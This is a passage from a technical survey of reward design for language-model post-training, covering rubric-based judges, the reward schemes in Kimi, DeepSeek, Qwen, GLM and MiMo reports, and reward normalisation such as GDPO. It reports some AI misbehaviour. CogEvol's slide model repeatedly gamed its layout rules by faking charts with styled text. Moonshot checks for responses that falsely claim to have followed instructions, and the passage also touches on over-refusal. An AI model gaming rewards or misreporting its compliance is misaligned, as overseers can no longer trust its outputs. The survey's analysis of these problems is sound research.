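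The gain is concentrated where style is misleading. On RM-Bench's hard subset, where the wrong response is the more polished one, the conditioned model scores 80.5 and the Bradley-Terry model 64.2. On the easy subset, the Bradley-Terry model leads 89.2 to 85.5. Stating a principle seems to make the model rely less on style, which slightly lowers its accuracy when the correct response is also the more polished one.

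#### Effect on a trained model

For reinforcement learning, the researchers built a second version of the reward model, based on Qwen3-32B, that reasons step by step before it answers "Yes" or "No". It scored higher still, with 86.2 on RM-Bench and 81.4 on JudgeBench. They used it to train another copy of Qwen3-32B with GRPO. The trained model's score on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training on the Bradley-Terry score. On WildBench, another set of real requests, its score rose from 67.6 to 70.3, while Bradley-Terry training lowered it slightly to 67.4.

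These are large gains, but the two reward models differ in more than the principles. The conditioned model reasons at length and took 512 node-hours to train, while the Bradley-Terry model produces its score in one step and took 30. The researchers also trained a Llama model with the fast version of the conditioned reward, but without a comparable Bradley-Terry run. The policy results are therefore evidence for the method as a whole, and the benchmark table is better evidence for the principles themselves.

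In this training, each prompt had one extracted principle, and the reward measured only how well the response followed it. A clear but wrong answer could earn the full reward on a prompt whose principle was clarity, so the balance between clarity and accuracy depended on how many prompts had each principle. The mix of prompts similarly affected the balance between safety and over-refusal in OpenAI's experiments.

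### OpenRubrics: learning a rubric from a comparison

A full rubric leaves more of the weighing of criteria to the reward model, but each prompt needs its own rubric. Language models that write rubrics from the prompt alone tend to list generic virtues. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues also show the rubric-writing model a preferred and a rejected response and ask it what distinguishes them.

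One prompt asks for the sentence "I was delighted to hear from you" in the negative. The preferred response is "I was not delighted to hear from you" and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". The resulting rubric has one hard rule, a requirement stated in the prompt, which is to rewrite the sentence in its negative form. It also has two principles, qualities the prompt leaves unstated, which are to preserve the original meaning while negating it and to keep the grammatical structure. Both responses are negative, so the deciding criterion is a principle drawn from comparing the two responses.

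The researchers then ask the same language model to judge the pair again using the rubric, and they discard the rubric if the model's choice differs from the original label. This removes criteria that favor the response the label marks as worse, but the label often does not come from a person. Two existing preference reward models ranked the responses to the science and medicine prompts, and programs checked the constraints for one set of instruction-following prompts. A medical rubric in this collection is therefore an attempt to explain a preference model's choice, and it can inherit that model's biases.

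Rubric-RM consists of two copies of Qwen3-8B, which the team fine-tuned using about 35,700 prompts. One writes a rubric from the prompt alone. The other reads the prompt, the rubric and two responses, and picks the better response. Because the rubric exists before any response does, a developer can read it, correct it and reuse it for every rollout on that prompt.

#### What the 8.4% measures

Rubric-RM averaged 70.1% over ten test sets, and the best comparable 7B reward model averaged 61.7%. The reported gain of 8.4% is this difference in percentage points, and it comes mostly from tests of explicit instructions. On PPE-IFEval, which checks format constraints, Rubric-RM scored 67.0 and that 7B model scored 55.2. On HelpSteer3, which tests general preferences, they scored 67.0 and 65.2.

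The competing models started from other base models, so part of the gap may be unrelated to rubrics. A closer comparison is with Qwen3-8B itself, which averaged 57.7 when prompted to write a rubric and then judge by it. Training raised that average by 12.4 points. But there was no control judge trained on the same pairs without a rubric, so we can't tell how much the rubric contributes beyond the preference data.

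### Rubric-ARM: training the writer and the judge in turn

In Rubric-RM, one model imitates good rubrics and the other imitates correct verdicts. Neither receives any feedback on how well they work together. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, add that feedback. Their system, Rubric-ARM, starts with similar imitation training and then applies GRPO to the two models alternately:

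1. With the writer fixed, the judge earns a point when its verdict matches the preference label. It also earns a format reward for addressing every criterion before it decides.
2. With the judge fixed, the writer earns a point when the judge reaches the correct verdict using its rubric.

The judge and the rubric writer take turns training to reduce noise. Suppose the judge has a 70% chance of a correct verdict with a given rubric. While that rubric stays fixed, the judge's reward varies only because the verdict may be right or wrong. The writer's reward also varies because each new rubric changes the chance of a correct verdict. The researchers show that, under an assumption about the relative size of the two models' gradients, the writer's updates are noisier early in training, so they train the judge first, on one stored rubric per prompt.

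Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 on the same ten test sets, up from Rubric-RM's 70.1. The average fell to 72.4 when the writer was trained before the judge, and to 72.6 without the format reward. Most of each loss came from one test of precise instructions, where the score fell from 41.9 to 24.4 and 25.6 respectively. The average loss on the other nine tests was under a point. With a vote over five sampled verdicts, the scores on the precise-instruction test rose to 39.4 and 43.8, compared with 46.2 for the full method, so inconsistency in the judge probably caused much of the loss.

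Neither ablation keeps the writer frozen throughout. The gain over Rubric-RM could therefore come mainly from reinforcement learning on the judge, with better rubrics adding little. Testing this would take one more training run.

#### Policies trained on the verdicts

Xu and colleagues used Rubric-ARM to choose the better response in each pair, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on those choices with DPO. The last column is the average of four win rates on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, two tests of general preference.

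| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InfoBench | General preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 41.0 |
| ArmoRM, a preference reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 43.2 |
| Skywork, a preference reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 47.9 |
| Rubric-RM | 79.5 | 83.0 | 48.6 |
| Rubric-ARM | 80.4 | 83.7 | 51.7 |

On IFEval, training on the plain preference models' choices made the language model slightly worse at following instructions, while training on the rubric-based models' choices made it better, as one would hope from a reward that uses the instructions as criteria. On general preference, Rubric-RM is barely ahead of Skywork, and Rubric-ARM has a clearer lead.

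Small gaps in the table deserve little weight. The preference models' figures come from an earlier project. When the Rubric-RM team repeated that project's evaluation of the untrained model on InfoBench, it got 76.0 instead of 78.1. The trained models' InfoBench scores differ from one another by less than those 2.1 points.

Rubric-ARM can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Its judge compares pairs of responses instead of scoring them individually, so each rollout is compared with one reference response from the model being trained. The judge sees each pair in both orders, because judges tend to favour one position. A rollout earns 1 for winning both times, 0.5 for winning once and 0 for losing both. GRPO with this reward raised an average over instruction-following and preference tests from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 using RM-R1, a reasoning judge without a separately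 trained rubric writer. The reward has only three possible values, so ties are likely once most rollouts beat the reference.

### C2: when the rubric is wrong

A judge that follows its rubric will also follow a bad one. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) measured the harm on 300 pairs from the hard subset of RM-Bench. They trained two judges to predict preferences, had the judges' base models write five rubrics for each pair, and used GPT-5 to grade the rubrics from 1 to 5. In the table, high-quality rubrics are those graded 4 or 5, and low-quality rubrics are those graded 1 or 2.

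| Rubric shown to the judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| High quality | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Low quality | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Rubrics that a model writes for itself had almost no effect on average, because the good and bad ones roughly cancelled out and most barely changed the judge's confidence. A low-quality rubric lowered performance by more than 10 points. GPT-5 graded the rubrics partly on how well they separated the better response from the worse one, so a high grade partly reflects whether the rubric favors the right answer. A developer who doesn't know the right answer therefore can't count on the gain from good rubrics. The harm from bad rubrics is still real, because nobody grades rubrics during ordinary use.

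#### Learning which rubrics to trust

C2 trains on rubrics of both kinds and needs only ordinary preference pairs. Let m be the base model's margin for the correct verdict:

m = log p(correct) − log p(wrong)

Here m₀ is the margin without a rubric and m(r) the margin with rubric r. For each pair, the base model writes 16 rubrics, and the researchers label them as follows:

helpful: m(r) > max(0, m₀)

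misleading: m(r) < min(0, m₀)

Suppose the model gives the correct response a probability of 62% without a rubric. A rubric that raises this to 80% is helpful, and one that lowers it to 30% is misleading. One that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the model still favors the correct response. For each pair of responses, the researchers keep the most helpful and the most misleading rubric.

The rubric writer then learns through DPO to prefer the helpful rubric. The judge learns through GRPO on pairs, some with a rubric and some without. When it has a rubric, it must first label the rubric helpful or misleading, and it earns separate rewards for the right label, the right verdict and the right format. In use, if the judge labels a rubric misleading, the system discards the rubric and asks the judge for a verdict without one.

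Kawabata and Sugawara compared C2 with a reasoning judge trained on the same 5,000 preference pairs but without rubrics, and repeated each training run three times. C2 raised the average across four benchmarks from 55.0 to 58.3 with Tulu3-8B and from 74.7 to 78.5 with Qwen3-8B. The largest gain was 6.5 points, with Qwen3-8B on RM-Bench, where Tulu3-8B gained only 0.7.

C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens per verdict as the plain judge, but it still scored roughly two to three points higher on RewardBench when the plain judge used the same number of tokens for majority voting. C2 also trained on nearly three times as many examples, all built from the same pairs. The extra examples alone don't convincingly explain its lead, because a version trained only on helpful rubrics, with about twice as many examples as the plain judge, did much worse than full C2. With Tulu3-8B, that version averaged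 60.9 on three of the benchmarks, compared with 64.5 for full C2 and 61.4 for the plain judge. Training only on helpful rubrics had apparently taught the judge to rely on any rubric it was given.

C2 was also less affected by low-quality rubrics. As their share rose from 10% to 90%, the plain Qwen3-8B judge's score fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell from 76% to 70%. With Tulu3-8B and mostly good rubrics, C2 was slightly worse than the plain judge, probably because it rejected useful ones. Training language models with DPO on C2's choices instead of the plain judge's raised their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 19.0% to 25.0% for Tulu3-8B and from 38.2% to 40.9% for Qwen3-8B.

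#### Preference gets the last word

C2 defines a rubric as misleading whenever it leads the judge away from the preferred response, which is a problem for a hybrid reward. Suppose a developer forbids a chatbot to recommend specific medicines, but people preferred a response that recommended one. A rubric with this rule would push the judge towards the other response, so C2's procedure would label the rubric misleading.

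C2 trains the judge to let the preference override the rule. This is appropriate for a rubric that a model has guessed, but not for a rule that the developer intends to enforce, which should override the preference, as it does with a gate. Mandatory rules would therefore have to stay outside the part that the judge may discard.

### Do the verdicts follow the criteria?

Rubric-RM, Rubric-ARM and C2 all learn to reproduce preference labels. Rubric-ARM's judge, for instance, receives the same reward for a correct verdict whether it relied on the rubric or on a general impression of the responses. RLBFF's model instead learns from yes-or-no judgements on single principles, but it could still judge accurately from a general impression if good responses tend to satisfy most principles. Changing the criteria and checking whether the verdict changes would show how much the criteria matter.

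In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) randomly deleted a few criteria from each rubric in a training set and retrained the reward model. Accuracy never fell more than 0.42 points below the original 95.65%. They conclude that the rubrics were redundant, which is plausible because most contained at least seven criteria. But the result is equally consistent with a model that barely used the criteria. Deleting criteria at test time, without retraining, would have been more revealing, because retraining gave the model a chance to adapt.

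The same paper compares judging with and without a rubric, using Qwen3-8B. Rubrics written in one step raised accuracy on RewardBench from 79.7 to 86.0, but on RM-Bench only from 74.7 to 75.0. The paper's own method reached 86.1 on RM-Bench by analysing both responses before writing the rubric. In one published case, a response broke off mid-sentence, and the rubric's first rule was that the answer must not do so. The judge applied the rule, but the rubric writer had already found the flaw. C2's writer also sees both responses, so part of its gain may also come from the writer passing its verdict to the judge through the rubric. Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM avoid this by writing rubrics from the prompt alone.

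Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA built PrincipleBench to test whether a reward model follows a stated principle. It has 487 pairs of responses in which three annotators agreed that one response satisfied a principle, such as avoiding repetition, and the other did not. Their fast conditioned model chose correctly 91.6% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the Bradley-Terry model, which never sees the principle. The response that satisfies the principle is evidently almost always the better one overall, so a high score on this test is weak evidence that a model follows instructions.

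The version that reasons step by step scored only 83.8% on PrincipleBench, although it was the best on the other two benchmarks. The researchers suspect that its reasoning focuses on correctness even when the question is about clarity or repetition. If so, the stronger model follows the stated criteria less closely. The researchers used this model to train Qwen3-32B.

In the RLBFF benchmark results, the reward model judged answers to JudgeBench's reasoning problems on "ethical compliance". It picked the right answer 74.5% of the time with that principle, compared with 69.4% when it judged "accuracy of information". The percentages fit a set of 98 problems, so the difference would be only five problems. But ethics gives little basis for choosing between two answers to a reasoning problem, and a model that applied the principle literally should have scored close to chance.

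Results on the safety prompts in RM-Bench are similar. The model scored 96.9 when given principles about compliance. When asked about accuracy instead, it still scored 92.2, slightly above the Bradley-Terry model's 91.4. The right principle adds a few points, but the model is already good at identifying the better response without it.

Kawabata and Sugawara's low-quality rubrics are the best evidence that criteria matter. Accuracy with Qwen3-8B differed by 25 points between good and bad rubrics, so the choice of rubric must have changed the outcome on at least a quarter of the pairs. These were hard pairs, where the judge was already unsure.

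These tests suggest that criteria decide close comparisons and general preference decides most of the others. This is useful for ranking two decent answers but much less reassuring for a safety rule, where the response that breaks the rule may be far more attractive. A developer could test this case by collecting pairs with a clear favourite, writing a criterion that only the other response satisfies, and counting how often the model's verdict switches. Repeating the test with the opposite criterion would show whether the model responds to the criterion's meaning or just to the presence of a rubric.

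### Changing a rule and checking a score

A developer can change a rule for a conditioned model by editing a line of text, without retraining anything, whereas a new rule in OpenAI's rule-based rewards may need a new proposition, a prompt for the grader and another fit of the weights. However, the edit may have less effect than intended, and only a test like the one above can reveal that.

Changing how much a rule counts is harder, because a conditioned judge has no explicit weight to raise, as a weighted sum does. The developer can only reword the rubric or retrain the model. Rubric-RM's distinction between hard rules and principles is a rough substitute. When one prompt asked for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs, two rival judges chose a response that broke the limit. Rubric-RM's judge applied the limit before comparing the imagery, and chose the other response.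 This resembles a gate, but the behavior is learned and could fail on the next prompt, whereas a program that counts paragraphs would enforce the limit every time.

A sum is also easier to audit, because each term shows what a rule added or subtracted. RLBFF keeps some of this transparency because it gives a separate probability for each principle, but a developer who wants to combine ten principles into one reward needs weights again. Rubric-ARM's judge writes a comment on every criterion, which may help to find mistakes. However, its training checks only that the comments are there and that the verdict is right, not that the verdict follows from the comments. To measure how much a criterion contributes, the developer has to delete it, run the judge again on many pairs and count the verdicts that change.

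## What developers of released models report

Most of the experiments described so far remove or replace one part of a reward at a time. Developers of released models seldom publish such tests, but their technical reports describe which signals they train on. The designs differ mainly in whether they score the same response with several signals or use a different signal for each kind of prompt.

### Kimi K2: a judge trained on preferences and checks

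Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K2 in July 2025. Its training reward for mathematics, logic and programming comes from known answers and unit tests. For requests with precise instructions, code checks requirements such as length, and a grader judges those that need interpretation. Moonshot also checks for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

For open-ended requests such as creative writing, K2 judges its own responses by comparing them in pairs against several rubrics. Some rubrics cover general qualities such as clarity, and others forbid habits such as opening with praise for the user's question. Moonshot's data team also writes additional rubrics for particular instructions. The design has no separate preference reward model, but Moonshot used preference data to train K2 as a judge before reinforcement learning began. It resembles the rubric-conditioned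 judges described in the previous section.

Moonshot also keeps training the judge during reinforcement learning, using responses to prompts with checkable answers. This combines the explicit scores and the learned preferences within the judge, instead of adding them with a formula. Moonshot expects the accuracy gained on checkable tasks to improve judgements on open-ended ones. This is plausible, but Moonshot's account of the method includes no test of it and no comparison with a version that leaves out one of the signals.

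Moonshot can mark a rubric as mandatory, but the judge may still weigh it against learned preferences, so failing a mandatory rubric doesn't automatically rule out a response. Moonshot acknowledges that K2 may sound more certain than it should because the rubrics discourage disclaimers and favour a single clear answer.

### One signal per prompt

Kimi K2 mostly assigns its reward signals by type of prompt, as DeepSeek had done in 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek used rules to score answers that a program could check, such as boxed answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model to score the rest. If a question had a free-form reference answer, the reward model checked whether the response matched it. Otherwise, it scored the response directly. DeepSeek trained this model on preference data that included the reasoning behind each reward.

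Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists three types of reward for general tasks. Rules check whether responses follow instructions and formats. A prompted grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compares responses with a reference answer, which avoids rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form. A reward model trained on human preferences scores responses without a reference answer. The Qwen team describes each type by the queries it suits, so each task seems to get one type, but a format rule and a preference score could also apply to the same response.

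A developer who assigns reward signals by prompt never has to decide how many preference points a correct answer is worth. Mixed requests are difficult to handle this way, such as when a user asks for the solution to a mathematics problem, explained so that a twelve-year-old can follow it. The table gives hypothetical scores for three responses to this request, with the advantages they would get under GRPO in brackets.

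| Response | Checker only | Judge only | Sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but terse | 1 (+0.71) | 0.4 (−1.39) | 1.4 (+0.07) |
| Correct and clear | 1 (+0.71) | 0.9 (+0.93) | 1.9 (+1.19) |
| Wrong but clear | 0 (−1.41) | 0.8 (+0.46) | 0.8 (−1.26) |

If the developer assigns this prompt to the checker, training reinforces the terse answer as much as the clear one. If the prompt goes to the judge, training reinforces a wrong answer and discourages a correct one. Only the sum of the two rewards ranks the correct and clear answer first and discourages the wrong one, and adding them requires choosing a weight. A developer could leave mixed prompts out of training, but users will still send them, and the model will then have to combine habits it learned from separate rewards.

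Assignment doesn't settle the balance between prompts either. The number of prompts of each kind matters, as OpenAI found with its mix of requests to refuse and requests to answer, and the size of the rewards can matter too. Kimi K2's training algorithm subtracts the mean reward for each prompt but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If half the responses to a mathematics problem earn 1 and half earn 0, each reward is 0.5 from the mean. If half the responses to a writing prompt earn 0.8 and half earn 0.6, each reward is 0.1 from the mean, so the writing prompt has a fifth of the influence. The balance here would be set by how Moonshot turns the judge's rankings into numbers, which it doesn't explain.

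A developer can also choose the scoring method for each response. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on training models for multi-step tasks, describes a router that uses information attached to each rollout to choose rules, a rubric or both. Its developers convert both kinds of score to 0 or 1, which puts them on a common scale. Using both suits mixed requests, if the attached information identifies them, but the two scores must then be combined into one reward. Requiring both to be 1 would create a gate, whereas averaging them would give half the reward to a response that fails only one.

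### Experts instead of mixed rewards

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek stops using reward models that produce a single score directly. Rules and test cases still score tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek prepares training data with rubrics and uses the language model itself as the judge. Reinforcement learning improves the model's judging along with its answers. DeepSeek says this approach makes scoring highly robust and needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations, but it doesn't accompany these claims with a comparison to the older kind of reward model.

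Even here, one response can receive more than one signal. V4 has three modes that differ in how long the model reasons, and the company applies a different length penalty in each. DeepSeek doesn't give the sizes of these penalties in its account of the training.

The larger change is what happens after the specialised training. DeepSeek used to finish with a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. For V4 it instead trains more than ten expert models for different fields, then trains one student model to imitate them on responses that the student writes. The student minimises:

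loss = w₁·KL(student, expert 1) + … + w_N·KL(student, expert N)

Each KL term measures how far the student's output probabilities are from one expert's. DeepSeek says the weights typically reflect the experts' relative importance, but gives no values.

These weights can serve the same purpose as the weights that balance terms in a reward. If they add up to 1, the loss is lowest when the student's probability for each response is proportional to a weighted geometric mean of the experts' probabilities. Suppose one expert gives a terse answer 90% of the time and a clear one 10%, while another gives a terse answer 20% of the time and a clear one 80%. With equal weights, the student's odds of giving a terse answer are √(9 × 0.25) = 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. With a weight of 0.75 on the first expert and 0.25 on the second, this probability rises to 79%.

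The link to rewards is exact in an idealised case. Since training with a KL penalty of strength γ multiplies a response's starting probability by exp(r / γ), two experts that start from the same model and use the same γ have a weighted geometric mean proportional to:

starting probability × exp((w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂) / γ)

Training on the weighted sum of the two rewards would produce only approximately this model, because DeepSeek's experts each went through their own fine-tuning first.

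In practice, DeepSeek probably has one expert supervise each response most of the time. It says the student learns selectively from the expert relevant to the task, such as the mathematics expert for mathematics, and it sorts the training samples by expert. This is again assignment by prompt, but the prompt determines the expert instead of the reward, and it is again unclear which one should govern a mixed request.

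Xiaomi uses a similar method for MiMo-V2-Flash. Programs and a grader check answers to problems with known solutions, while another grader uses detailed rubrics and reference answers to score helpfulness and safety. For web pages, a single grader uses a recording to judge appearance, function and whether the code runs. Xiaomi does not describe using a preference reward model for helpfulness or safety.

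Unlike DeepSeek's formula, Xiaomi's adds a reward to the imitation of the experts:

advantage = log(expert's probability / student's probability) + α · outcome advantage

The first term applies to each word or word fragment of a response, and the second reflects how good the outcome was. Both act on the same response, and a weight α, whose value Xiaomi doesn't give, balances them. Xiaomi compared training on the outcome reward alone, the expert alone and both, using one mathematics test and one programming test. It reports that its method matched or exceeded the strongest expert in most fields. This comparison is the closest thing to a component ablation for any of these models, but it compares imitation with a correctness reward, so it provides little evidence about how to balance a rubric against preferences.

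### Several signals on one response

OpenAI reports that its safety training combined scores for the same response, first with fitted weights and later, for GPT-5, by multiplying them. For general instruction following, *GLM-4.5* (2025), from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes a feedback system made up of fixed rules, a trained reward model and a model that critiques responses. Z.ai trains a reward model on preference annotations for its broader reinforcement learning, so this is the classic pairing of explicit scores with learned preferences. But for tool calls with a clear procedure, the reward comes from rules.

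Z.ai calls the robustness of the combined system crucial. In its published curve, scores on an instruction-following test rise along with the reward. This is reassuring, because over-optimisation would eventually make the two diverge. But the curve covers only the full system, and the rules alone might have produced the same rise, since an instruction-following test measures much of what rules can check.

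*GLM-5* (2026) reports that Z.ai's newer model still uses a mixture of rewards, from rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models. An outcome reward model scores the finished response, and a generative one writes out a judgement. Z.ai intends each to make up for the others' weaknesses. It is unclear from the name "outcome reward model" whether preferences are part of its training, so GLM-5 may or may not retain a preference reward model in the strict sense.

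Z.ai also adds human-written responses to the training data, because training only on model-written text tends to make a model verbose and formulaic. Human taste can therefore shape a model through examples as well as through the reward.

Moonshot moved towards combining reward types in its next model. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes applying generative reward models "on top of verified reward signals" for chat, programming, search and creating documents and other artifacts. The reward models grade qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and appearance. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics so that the model being trained can't overfit to one. The report's description of the reward doesn't include a formula for combining these grades with the verified rewards.

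Moonshot gives no formula, and "on top of" could mean that it adds the scores or multiplies them. If it adds them, a program that fails its tests could still beat a working one by getting a much higher grade, whereas multiplying them would give the failing program a score of zero.

#### A gate that switches on and off

Moonshot does give a formula for one part of K2.5's training, a method called Toggle that limits the length of responses. Training alternates between two phases. In the unrestricted phase, the reward is the usual score r. In the budget phase, it becomes:

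R = r if the average score for the prompt is below λ, or if the response is within its budget

R = 0 otherwise

The budget for each problem is a chosen percentile of the lengths of its correct responses, which Moonshot estimates once at the start. Suppose λ is 0.5 and six of eight responses are correct, but two of those six are too long. In the budget phase, those two get 0, the same as a wrong answer, so the mean is 0.5 and their advantage is −0.5. In the unrestricted phase, they get 1, the mean is 0.75 and their advantage is +0.25. (K2.5's algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation.)

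The condition on the average keeps this gate from removing the learning signal on hard problems. If only two of the eight responses were correct, the average would be 0.25 and the length limit would not apply. Moonshot tested Toggle on an earlier model, K2 Thinking, and reports 25% to 30% shorter outputs with a negligible effect on performance. It describes λ and the length of each phase as adjustable but doesn't give their values. The test is good evidence for combining correctness with a length limit, but it doesn't cover the generative reward models.

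### What the reports leave out

The following table puts the models side by side, in order of year.

| Model | Explicit scores | Preference or overall judgement | How the signals meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Answer rules, code tests | Reward model trained on preference data | Assigned by question |
| Qwen3 (2025) | Rules, comparison with a reference answer | Reward model trained on human preferences | Apparently assigned by task |
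| Kimi K2 (2025) | Known answers, code tests, instruction checks | The model itself, using rubrics | Assigned by prompt; checkable tasks also train the judge |
| GLM-4.5 (2025) | Rules | Preference reward model, critique model | Combined for instruction following |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (2026) | Answer checks, code tests | Grader with rubrics and reference answers | Assigned by task; experts then teach one model |
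| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | Outcome rules, token budget | Generative graders with several rubrics | Graders added "on top of" verified rewards |
| GLM-5 (2026) | Rules | Outcome and generative reward models | Blended |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Rules, code tests, length penalties | The model itself, using rubrics | Assigned by task; experts then teach one model |

Three of the four models from 2024 and 2025 were clearly trained with a preference reward model. In the 2026 models, judges that write out an evaluation have largely replaced it, with GLM-5 as a possible exception. Shan and Shao find that developers often only partly document the use of rubrics in Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. A research project such as *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, by contrast, publishes its full formula and trains versions with parts left out.

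One recent report on a more specialised system does give a weight. *CogEvol* (2026) describes a model that creates learning materials, with this reward for slides:

R = 0.6 · visual grade + 0.4 · rule score

Both scores run from 0 to 5, so a 1-point lead on the visual grade offsets a 1.5-point deficit on the rules. A model that can read images gives the visual grade. The rules measure the layout, for instance whether elements overlap or a table runs off the slide.

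*CogEvol*'s developers went through five versions of the rules because the model kept finding ways around them. At one point it imitated charts with styled text, which the chart rules didn't cover, so the developers added a penalty for fake charts. The visual grade evidently hadn't been enough to discourage them, despite its larger weight. The developers also found a bug in how the program processed coordinates. Until they fixed it, the rule score had too little signal to constrain the layout, and the rules had much less influence than their weight of 0.4 implied.

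## How the balance between the parts is set

The slide-making model at the end of the previous section was trained with a weight of 0.4 on its layout rules, but that weight had little effect because a bug left too little signal in the rule scores. Even without a bug, a stated weight can mislead, because a score's influence also depends on how much the score varies between responses to the same prompt.

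### Stated and effective weights

Suppose GRPO trains on R = w₁·r + w₂·s, where r is the preference score and s the rule score. Let σ_r, σ_s and σ_R be the standard deviations of the two scores and of the total within one group of rollouts. Let z_r and z_s be the standardised scores, meaning how many standard deviations a response lies above or below the group mean. Then:

advantage = (w₁·σ_r·z_r + w₂·σ_s·z_s) / σ_R

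The effective weight of each part is its stated weight times its spread. Dividing by σ_R scales both parts equally, so it doesn't change their balance. The table shows four responses, with a stated weight of 1 on each part.

| Response | Preference score | Rule score | Plain sum | Standardised preference | Standardised rule | Sum of standardised scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1.34 | −1 | 0.34 |
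| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.45 | 1 | 1.45 |
| C | −2 | 0 | −2 | −0.45 | −1 | −1.45 |
| D | −6 | 1 | −5 | −1.34 | 1 | −0.34 |

The standard deviation is 4.47 for the preference scores and 0.5 for the rule scores, so the preference scores have about nine times as much influence on the sum. Adding the raw scores ranks A first even though A breaks the rule, and D last even though D follows it. Standardising both sets of scores before adding them gives them equal influence and ranks B first. Multiplying the raw rule scores by 8.9 would have had the same effect on this prompt.

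That weight would be far too large on a prompt where people's preferences are weaker. If the preference scores were 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6, their spread would be 0.45, and a plain sum with equal weights would already put B first. The same stated weight can therefore produce a nine-to-one balance on one prompt and an even balance on another. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on training a model to turn music into programs, warns that rewards with high variance can dominate a sum even when other rewards have substantial weights.

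Overlap between criteria also changes their influence. If three criteria with equal spreads always pass or fail together, their sum varies three times as much as one criterion alone, compared with 1.7 times if they are independent. A rubric that describes one quality in three ways therefore gives it extra weight. In a related example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), which studies evaluation rather than training, equal weights cause a response that correctly names Paris as the capital of France to lose to a wrong one that has a heading and a friendly closing.

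*MatrixReward* (2026) lowers the weight of criteria whose results are highly correlated across rollouts, then combines these weights with the importance assigned to each criterion in advance. The parts of a hybrid reward can overlap in the same way. If a preference model gives long answers higher scores and a rubric rewards coverage, both parts reward length.

### GDPO: standardising each reward separately

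Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, present a version of GRPO that standardises every reward within the group before combining them. The name stands for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. For reward k, the method computes:

A_k = (r_k − group mean of r_k) / group standard deviation of r_k

A = w₁·A₁ + … + w_n·A_n

It then standardises the combined values across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this step, some of the researchers' training runs failed to converge.

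The motivating example for GDPO has two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards. If one rollout earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1. If the other earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. Ordinary GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases, using a standard deviation that divides by n − 1. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second, before the batch step, so earning both rewards produces a stronger update.

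With equal weights, GDPO does not separate three rollouts that each total 1 when two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, although the GDPO paper claims that it does. The standardised values are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) for the first reward and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15) for the second, so they cancel exactly.

*BalCapRL* (2026), on training models to caption images, makes a more careful argument for standardising each reward separately when rewards are continuous. Ordinary GRPO cannot distinguish reward combinations with the same weighted total, whereas separate standardising generally can. This is an improvement only if the weights were arbitrary. A developer who chose them so that equal totals mean equally good responses would not want the algorithm to treat those responses differently.

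#### Results on tool use, mathematics and code

In the first experiment, small Qwen2.5 models learned to call software tools. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The table gives percentages for the 1.5B model, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
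| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |

For the 3B model, GDPO beat GRPO by 1.7 points on accuracy and 0.6 on format. The researchers see the complete failure on format in the third row as a sign of unstable training, but the effective weights may also explain it. When all the calls in a group are equally correct, only the format reward separates them, and GRPO's division scales that difference up to the size a correctness difference would have. Without the division, a format difference of 1 is small next to the correctness differences on other prompts, which can reach 6. Putting both rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 before adding them would be a simple remedy, but this comparison doesn't include it.

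In the mathematics experiment, both rewards were 0 or 1. One was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. These are the results on AIME, a competition test, in percent:

| Model | Accuracy: untrained | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit: untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
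| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

All six trained models are less accurate than their untrained versions, but GDPO reduces accuracy less than GRPO does. Across five tests and three models, GDPO produces fewer over-long answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy is higher in ten, equal in one and lower in four. The claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO therefore holds for length but is too strong for accuracy.

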